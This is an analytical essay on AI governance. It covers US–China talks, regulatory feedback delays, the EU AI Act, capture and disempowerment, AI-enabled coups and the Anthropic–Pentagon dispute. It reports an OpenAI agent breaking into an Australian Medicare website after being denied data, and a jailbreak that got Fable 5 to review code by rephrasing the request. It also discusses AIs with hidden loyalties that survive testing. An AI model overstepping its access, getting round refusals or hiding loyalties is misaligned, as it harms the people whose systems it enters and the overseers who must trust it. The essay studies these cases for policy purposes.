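Outsiders took five or six years to notice the CFC-11 emissions, about ten to uncover Iraq's programme, and nearly twenty to get an admission from Moscow. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, a hidden AI project could succeed in less time than any of these took. Outsiders detected the Soviet nuclear test within days, but by then the Soviet Union had a working bomb. The record is biased because it leaves out secret programmes that nobody found, and because treaties that countries quietly keep attract less attention than scandals.

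### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but are far from agreeing to inspections. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In May 2026 China confirmed that it would hold formal talks with the United States on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). They had held the first round by 24 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

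Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

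Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government could quickly explain that no official had ordered the break-in, though the Chinese government might not believe it.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful to both. Barnett wants them also to tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do, because a later agreement on inspections would need that information.

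Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI must not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details about what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

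The military understanding covers more than the nuclear one of 2024, but it has very little detail. The American broadcaster VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz, China's account committed both countries to keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained by 28 November how the arrangement would work.

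Human approval may be a weak check in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organization in Washington, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI's recommendations. Even a strict rule about military decisions would leave both countries free to train any AI they liked.

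The incident channel resembles the secure lines in the second stage of the MIRI researchers' path to a full agreement. But the two countries have not announced an agreement to track each other's chips, which is part of the first stage.

The United States and China are also still fighting over advanced chips. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to them, including access to chips that Chinese organizations rent in other countries. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Barnett would rather have small buyers around the world rent chips than own them, because rented chips stay in large data centres that inspectors can find. Closing that option to Chinese customers may protect the American lead, but it gives China another reason to make its own chips, which would leave the United States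 with less control over the supply. Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in American data centres. But his announcement in November came after he had long resisted any guardrails, which supports Barnett's view that political refusals can be reversed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

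## Governments as slow feedback systems

Even if Trump and Xi agree on inspections, their governments will have to keep revising the rules as AI changes. One objection to central authority is that governments can't do this fast enough. On this view, a government is a feedback system, like a thermostat. Officials notice a harm, deliberate, act, watch what happens and adjust. Each step adds to the feedback delay, which is the time between a harm and its correction. If AI improves a great deal during the delay, the correction will address a problem that has since changed.

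In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, Schneier (2023) describes every form of government as a process that turns people's preferences into group decisions and uses feedback to correct them. He argues that governments could safely wait to react until after harm occurred because one person could do only limited damage. Waiting is no longer safe if one laboratory or company can harm everybody. He also expects technology to take over the work of institutions that can't keep up with it, as Twitter did when it began deciding what people could say in public.

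The argument doesn't need officials to be stupid or corrupt. Wise and honest officials would still fail if their decisions always arrived too late.

### What a central authority can know and do

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby explained one reason control is difficult. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. Suppose an agency has five possible responses to 100 kinds of AI failure, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each kind. The agency can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 20. If only one outcome is acceptable, it needs at least 100 responses. More capable AI can presumably fail in more ways, so an agency with a fixed set of responses would have less control over the outcome as AI improved.

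But cutting the power to a data centre has much the same result whatever the AI inside was doing, so this one response, though it also stops useful work, can deal with many different failures. Ashby's law is therefore a bigger problem for an agency that lets developers go ahead and corrects each fault than for one that forbids large training runs.

Friedrich Hayek made a related point about economic planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places and is spread among many people. A planner can't collect it all before it goes out of date, but prices let people adjust to each other without a planner. Similarly, an engineer who saw an AI model do something odd this morning has information that no government ministry has.

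This is a good reason to doubt that officials could manage AI research in detail, but a weaker reason to leave safety to the market, because prices carry little information about harm to people outside the transaction. Hayek's planner also had to run a whole economy, while a chip inspector mainly has to know where the chips are. Schneier thinks coordination has become easier since Hayek wrote, and points out that Walmart and Amazon compete successfully although each plans its business centrally.

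Regulators also face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster progress leaves less time between these stages. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse, which is roughly the purpose of Barnett's early steps, such as putting location trackers in new chips.

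Some writers go further and describe governments as slow artificial agents. The novelist Charles Stross argued in a 2017 talk, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, that corporations are already slow AIs that pursue goals such as profit through staff who follow rules. The political theorist David Runciman makes a similar comparison that includes states in *The Handover* (2023). People built states and corporations to outlast any individual, and these bodies can do things that none of their members would have chosen. On this view, a state that regulates AI is itself an artificial agent, made of people and slower than the systems it is trying to control.

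The comparison is useful as a warning, but we can't use it to determine how slow is too slow. It applies to AI companies as much as to governments.

### How much delay is too much

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, has an exact answer for one very simple case, given here as an illustration. Let x be the amount by which some danger exceeds the level people accept. Without any correction, x grows at rate a. A regulator pushes back in proportion to x, with strength k, but it acts on information that is τ months old:

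dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

The regulator can bring x back to zero and keep it there only if aτ is less than 1. This follows from a theorem in Richard Bellman and Kenneth Cooke's textbook *Differential-Difference Equations* (1963). Something that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a months, so the delay τ must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. If danger grew at the same rate, the longest tolerable delay would be about 10 months at the slower rate and just under 6 months at the faster one.

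A stronger reaction can't make up for a late one. If the reaction strength k is too small, the danger grows faster than the regulator reduces it. If k is too large, the regulator keeps acting after the problem has gone, then relaxes for too long, and the swings get bigger each time. With a four-month doubling time and a three-month delay, the correction works if k is between 1 and 2.4 times the growth rate. A five-month delay shrinks that range to between 1 and 1.23 times, and at about 5.8 months no value of k works.

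The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make it too pessimistic:

- A regulator can look at trends. One that also responds to how fast the danger is changing can cope with nearly twice the delay, and one with a perfect forecast could in principle cope with any delay.
- Regulation can slow the growth itself. If the doubling time rose to a year, the tolerable delay would rise to about 17 months.
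- Officials may need to stop a project only once, without keeping anything in balance afterwards.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Officials can't measure danger accurately or intervene as strongly as they like, and some damage is permanent. We also don't know whether danger grows in step with the length of tasks AI can complete. So the model doesn't give governments a deadline of 5.8 months, but it does explain why a delay that was harmless with cars could be disastrous with AI.

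### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, had to follow its rules from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, 24 months after the Act entered into force. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. The limit in the simple model corresponds to about 2.7-fold growth.

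The whole process took more than five years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the start of the enforcement powers. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year and a half after the proposal, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

A regulator with good forecasts could plan for such a delay, but anyone planning 24 months ahead in 2024 would have had to choose between forecasts of 64-fold and 11-fold growth. A rule that suits one could be badly wrong for the other.

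Lawmakers chose a gradual start to give companies time to prepare, so not all of the 24 months should count as slowness. More importantly, the delay in creating a power is different from the delay in using it. The Commission can now open a case without waiting for another law, so acting could take weeks or months instead of years. But if AI causes a harm the Act doesn't cover, Europe has to go through much of the lawmaking process again.

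### The Medicare breach

An Australian case from 2026 is an unusually detailed record of a government reacting to AI. OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

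Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the reforms the government announced in November.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
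| The agent breaks into the website | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has a record of the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia takes the website offline | 15 September | 5 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 4 |
| The government announces reforms | 10 November | 52 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 88 days of delay before the website went offline. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach began.) The company discovered the breach only by looking back through billions of test and training runs, then took four weeks to tell anyone in the Australian government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's head Sam Altman about a week before the email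 arrived.

So this is better evidence that companies are slow than that governments are. But the government had not noticed the breach, and might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not written. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

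The government was also slow in small ways once it had the email. OpenAI had sent the warning to a public inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day, and nobody looked at the message for almost 36 hours. A weekend then added to the delay. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on the ninth day, after someone in a minister's office asked whether anybody had told the institute, since people would want to know when it found out.

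A day and a half would once have been a quick response. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, an attacker who found the flaw when OpenAI's email arrived could have used it a day before anyone opened the message.

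The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans a new regulator that can penalize companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties, but the government has not decided how long they would have. A three-day limit counted from 12 August would have eliminated 26 of OpenAI's 83 days, but none of the 54 days before that date.

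It also plans to bring in AI safety legislation in 2027. Even if a bill arrived on 1 January, it would come more than six months after the breach. That delay exceeds the simple model's limit if the doubling time is four months, but not if it is seven. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no existing law, so a new one was needed. Federal police, however, said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

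### Governments that use AI

Governments might shorten their delays by using AI to read incident reports, search for software flaws and check whether companies follow the rules. In the United States, the public sector started well behind private employers. By early 2025, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the gap was growing. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left a small share for the civilian agencies that would write and enforce most AI rules.

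The number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. But this count doesn't show whether agencies decide anything faster, and the position may have changed considerably since then. The causes of slow adoption are harder to remove. Agencies pay engineers less than companies do, buy technology through complicated procedures, and keep their data in old systems that don't work well together.

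If AI keeps improving exponentially, an agency whose AI is always two years behind the best will face a growing gap in capability. If capability doubles every four months, the best systems would be 64 times as capable as the agency's, though only by the measure used to track the doubling.

If governments rushed to catch up after a crisis, officials would have less time to test the AI systems they adopted, and would probably buy them from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Regulators who couldn't do their work without a company's AI would struggle to switch it off.

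Australia's experience in October 2026 was more encouraging. Security researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language, and Australian agencies took down several government websites and urgently repaired them. The researchers worked outside government, which fits Hayek's point that knowledge is dispersed, but the agencies could act on the findings without waiting for a new law.

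### The order against Claude Fable 5

Governments can act even faster with emergency powers. In the clearest case of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use.

Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then found what they described as a way around its safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's head, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and then imposed export controls.

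The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The order reached the company at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

The government therefore went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, partly because it didn't wait for Congress. According to Just Security, a legal publication, the order most likely relied on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies that export chips to China.

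This is a strong counterexample to the claim that governments can't act quickly, but the warning reached Washington by luck. If Jassy had called a week later, officials might have learned about the problem a week later. The shutdown also worked because Anthropic was an American company that ran the models on computers it controlled. The same order would have been nearly useless against a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

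It is also unclear whether the government was right to act. In thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a quoted statement by Katie Moussouris describes the test. Moussouris runs a security company and was apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand and in several steps. Moussouris said this should never have led to export controls. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

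Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. A White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Since the government didn't publish its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any harm.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules may not cover access to a model, because potential access to information doesn't count as releasing it. A court might later strike down this use of emergency power, which makes it a weak foundation for a permanent scheme.

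The government issued the order in about a day but took 18 days to lift it fully. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. In the meantime, companies that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost access to it. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government.

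The order also affected other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, though it said such oversight shouldn't become the norm.

### Speed and rashness

Deliberation gives people time to discover that an alarm is false, so a faster government will also make more mistakes of the kind Moussouris described. How much evidence officials should demand depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a wrongful shutdown costs $1 billion, and ignoring a genuine alarm for a month costs $10 billion. Acting at once is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 9% chance of being genuine. If ignoring it would cost $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance is enough.

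This supports quick action against extreme dangers, but it also means that most emergency orders could prove unnecessary. At the 0.1% threshold, officials might shut down hundreds of harmless systems for every dangerous one. Companies would stop reporting problems if each report could get their product shut down, and the government would lose the information it needed to act quickly.

An emergency order that expires automatically, like the thirty-day emergency changes in the MIRI draft, is a reasonable compromise because it allows a fast decision followed by a slow one on the same question. It doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as bombing a data centre.

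### Rules that need no new decision

Governments can also deliberate before the emergency. Schneier points out that they already do this with dangerous things such as aircraft and medicines, which are illegal unless regulators have approved them. If a law bans training runs above a certain size, officials who discover one don't have to debate whether such runs should be legal.

Even a slow legislature can write a rule that acts quickly, because some rules take effect without any official making a decision. If the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 7% in a day before mid-afternoon, stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes. The EU's AI Act works a little like this. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer.

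But fixed rules go out of date. Like the limits in the MIRI draft, the EU's threshold will miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. Lawmakers could write a threshold that falls automatically each year, but they would have to guess the rate in advance and would restrict a growing amount of ordinary research.

Automatic rules also shorten only the delay caused by deliberation. In the Medicare case, the Australian government had nothing to deliberate about for the first 83 days, so an automatic shutdown would have saved at most the last five days. Schneier himself thinks precautionary rules are no longer enough, because a single person who breaks them may affect the whole world. A ban therefore depends on inspections that discover violations quickly, and the treaties described earlier often lacked them.

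### When the first error is fatal

All of this assumes that people survive the first harm and can learn from it. If the first serious failure of a superhuman AI killed everyone, a government that responded within an hour would do no better than one that took five years.

The slowness of governments is a poor argument for leaving prevention to AI companies, because companies and markets would fail in the same way. A company learns from lost customers and lawsuits, investors learn from falling share prices, and insurers raise their premiums after they have paid for a disaster. These signals may come sooner than legislation, but they still come after the harm. Companies can also be slow. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its own agent had done.

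Governments and companies can learn from near misses. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor, yet it led Australia to plan a regulator that could impose large penalties. But people can learn this way only if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. An AI clever enough to hide its intentions might not fail in small ways first, so for that danger the rule has to be in force, and someone has to be checking, before anything goes wrong.

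## Governments that stop serving their people

A government can have rules and inspectors in place early and still use them for purposes its people don't share. Faster decisions wouldn't fix this, because they would only let such a government do harm sooner.

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests instead of their own. Bengio points out that economists who study contracts and researchers who study AI have run into the same obstacle, which is that nobody can write down everything they want from an agent. A capable agent can therefore follow its instructions to the letter and still defeat their purpose.

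Government works through a chain of agents. Voters choose legislators, legislators instruct an agency, and the agency tells companies what to do. If each of these three steps preserved 80% of what people wanted at the step before (an invented figure), only about half of what voters wanted would remain after the third.

### How policy drifts away from voters

An election gives each voter one choice to cover hundreds of issues. Suppose 70% of voters want strict rules for AI, but only 2% would change their vote over the issue, while the industry can pay for enough advertising to sway 3%. A politician who wants to win will side with the industry, and most of her supporters who disagree will still vote for her.

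Lobbying involves a similar imbalance, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a safety rule costs five companies $200 million each and is worth $10 to each of 330 million people, the public gains $3.3 billion and the companies lose $1 billion. But each company has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists to avoid losing $200 million, while hardly anyone would lobby to gain $10. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. But some money also goes to the other side, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

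After a law passes, the industry can still capture the regulator. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, such as to keep out competitors. Capture doesn't require bribes. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

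An AI regulator would be at least as dependent, because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. An agency needs their help to judge whether a model is safe, but needs much less of it to count chips. A simple limit on computing should therefore be harder to capture than a safety test, although the industry can still lobby to raise the limit.

### Whose preferences become policy

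*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure the drift. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

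Gilens and Page found that the wishes of middle-income Americans predicted policy when considered alone. When they put the wishes of middle-income people, the rich and interest groups into one statistical model, the effect of the middle-income group nearly vanished, while the other two still had substantial effects. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, and about 18% of those that only one in five supported. Ordinary people also faced a strong bias towards the status quo. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

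Many newspapers reported this as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, but critics soon found that the data could not support so strong a conclusion. The preferences of the two income groups were strongly correlated (0.78), which makes it hard for any model to separate their effects. Together, the three influences explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same questions in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way about 98 times (53%) and the middle class about 87 times (47%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

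Gilens and Page replied that if ordinary people get what they want only when the rich want it too, they have democracy by coincidence. That may be true, but a coincidence that holds nine times in ten is still valuable. The critics were comparing income groups, so their count does little to weaken the finding about organized interests. Those interests are probably the bigger worry in AI policy, since wealth alone doesn't give a person more to gain from an unsafe model.

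### What Americans want from AI policy

Three national surveys asked Americans about AI rules in different ways. The Pew Research Center, which has no stake in AI policy, ran one. Gallup ran another with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Google's former head Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads and which campaigns against superintelligence, ran the third.

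| Survey | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | 21% too far, 58% not far enough |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Several policies on superhuman AI, from fast development to never building it | 64% wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never build it; 5% continue fast development |

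The Gallup result is the most convincing, because the question included a downside and the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that answer. None of the surveys measured how much people cared, so someone who ticked "not far enough" might never think about AI when voting. All three surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

Federal policy has only partly followed these preferences. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for the National Security Agency to test advanced models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial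 Intelligence* (2026) describes that testing as voluntary. Most people in the Gallup survey presumably wanted rules that would prevent developers from declining it.

Some states went further. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York followed in December with a similar law that requires incident reports within 72 hours. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. These laws meet the public's wish for rules but not the wish of the 64%, because a company that publishes its plan can still build superhuman AI.

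Lobbyists probably deserve some of the blame for the lack of a federal AI law in 2026, but the American system usually produces this result whoever is lobbying. According to Gilens and Page's figures, even a change with 80% public support fails to happen within four years more often than not. This is discouraging for state control, because a government may be too unresponsive to impose a halt that its people want, and once it has imposed one, the same inertia could keep the halt going after they have changed their minds.

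### When states no longer need their people

Governments pay attention to citizens only partly because of elections. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A state that wants educated workers has to build schools, and one that wants loyal soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* credits this dependence with much of the growth of political rights, including the move to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan after their rulers had invested in education.

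AI could end governments' dependence on their people without anyone planning it. If AIs do most of the work, most tax revenue comes from the companies that own them. If AIs run the police and the army, the government needs fewer people who might refuse an order. States that keep humans in these jobs will fall behind rivals that don't. People might still vote, but politicians would rely on AIs to draft and explain laws. Protests and strikes would do the state very little harm.

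The obvious remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people become less dependent on the market but more dependent on the state, just when the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough. The public could lose its influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

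People who worry that governments could stop serving their people point mainly to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so can do without taxing their citizens. Such governments often buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and ignore everyone else. But the evidence that oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped keep autocrats in power, especially since the 1970s. Both could be right if oil money mostly protects whatever system is already in place.

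Retired people are also hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Votes can evidently protect people whom the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need, and who expect to grow old themselves. We have no example of a democracy in which almost everyone was in the pensioners' position. Oil states still employ human soldiers, so the comparison with them may understate the danger.

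If a central authority halted AI near its present level, most states would depend on their people for longer. A guardian like Goertzel's Nanny, which uses robots to supply food, housing and security, would end that dependence almost at once.

### Coups without accomplices

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone trying to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines what could happen if someone does try. People who want to seize power have always needed many helpers, and the helpers can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

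If a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Replacing eight of them with AIs that always obey raises it to 64%. Real commanders watch one another before they decide, so their choices aren't independent, but replacing them with machines still removes people who might have refused.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could openly order that military AIs obey him above anyone else. A developer could give AIs a secret loyalty that survives testing, and those AIs could pass it on to successors they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to AIs that are far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning and persuasion. The would-be ruler could be a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

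They recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI for a coup, train AIs to refuse to help with one, let outsiders check the AIs for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. These measures are sensible, but a refusal rule can be hard to apply because a coup often looks legal to the people carrying it out. If a president orders the army to close the legislature and says the constitution allows it, the AI, or whoever wrote its rules, has to decide whether he is right.

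A ban on superhuman AI means nobody has the most useful tool for a coup. But Katzke and Futerman warned that a single government project to build superhuman AI would make a coup more likely to succeed.

### Tyranny that lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about a single government ruling the whole world. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the same 2008 book as Yudkowsky's, he asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended or softened. War destroyed some. In others, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, the dictator died and his successors believed less in the cause, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer.

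A world state would have no richer neighbours for comparison, no foreign armies to threaten it, and nowhere for its subjects to flee. Its remaining weakness would be succession, which Caplan thought technology might remove, for instance by extending the ruler's life. He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He would raise that to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all.

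The numbers are guesses, but the last two differ by a factor of 250, which reflects a definite view that most of the danger comes from having only one government. The argument applies fully to a singleton but less to a treaty among states that keep their own armies, because each state still has others outside its control. It would apply more if the treaty's enforcers became strong enough to overrule every member, as perfect enforcement would require.

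Bengio adds that authoritarian rulers would probably handle AI badly even if they wanted to be careful. A dictator can act quickly, but he tends to settle on one interpretation of events and act as if it were certain. Bengio compares this to a machine-learning method that keeps only the most likely explanation of its data, and democracy to one that weighs all the plausible explanations. If a new system has a 70% chance of being safe, a ruler who acts only on his best guess will launch it, while decision-makers who also weigh the 30% chance of disaster probably won't. Bengio also expects an authoritarian regime to care more about keeping power than about risks to its people or to humanity.

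This is a reason to have checks on whoever decides, and elections alone don't provide them. An elected government issued the order against Fable 5 and didn't publish its reasons. A parliament can also become overconfident, but it usually contains an opposition with a motive to point out the 30%, whereas the dictator's advisers have a strong motive not to.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

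Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is over who decides what an AI may do for a government. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

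On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused. He accepted that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, but argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He said today's AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, though he didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle and offered to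 help improve the technology. He also found the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. But he wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that the department would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, later said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the complaint is serious, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's permission.

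On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. A formal designation followed in early March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results.

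| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system | Depends on what the company does, not on its motive |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes, in violation of the First Amendment | No |
| Designation | Unlawful | Upheld |

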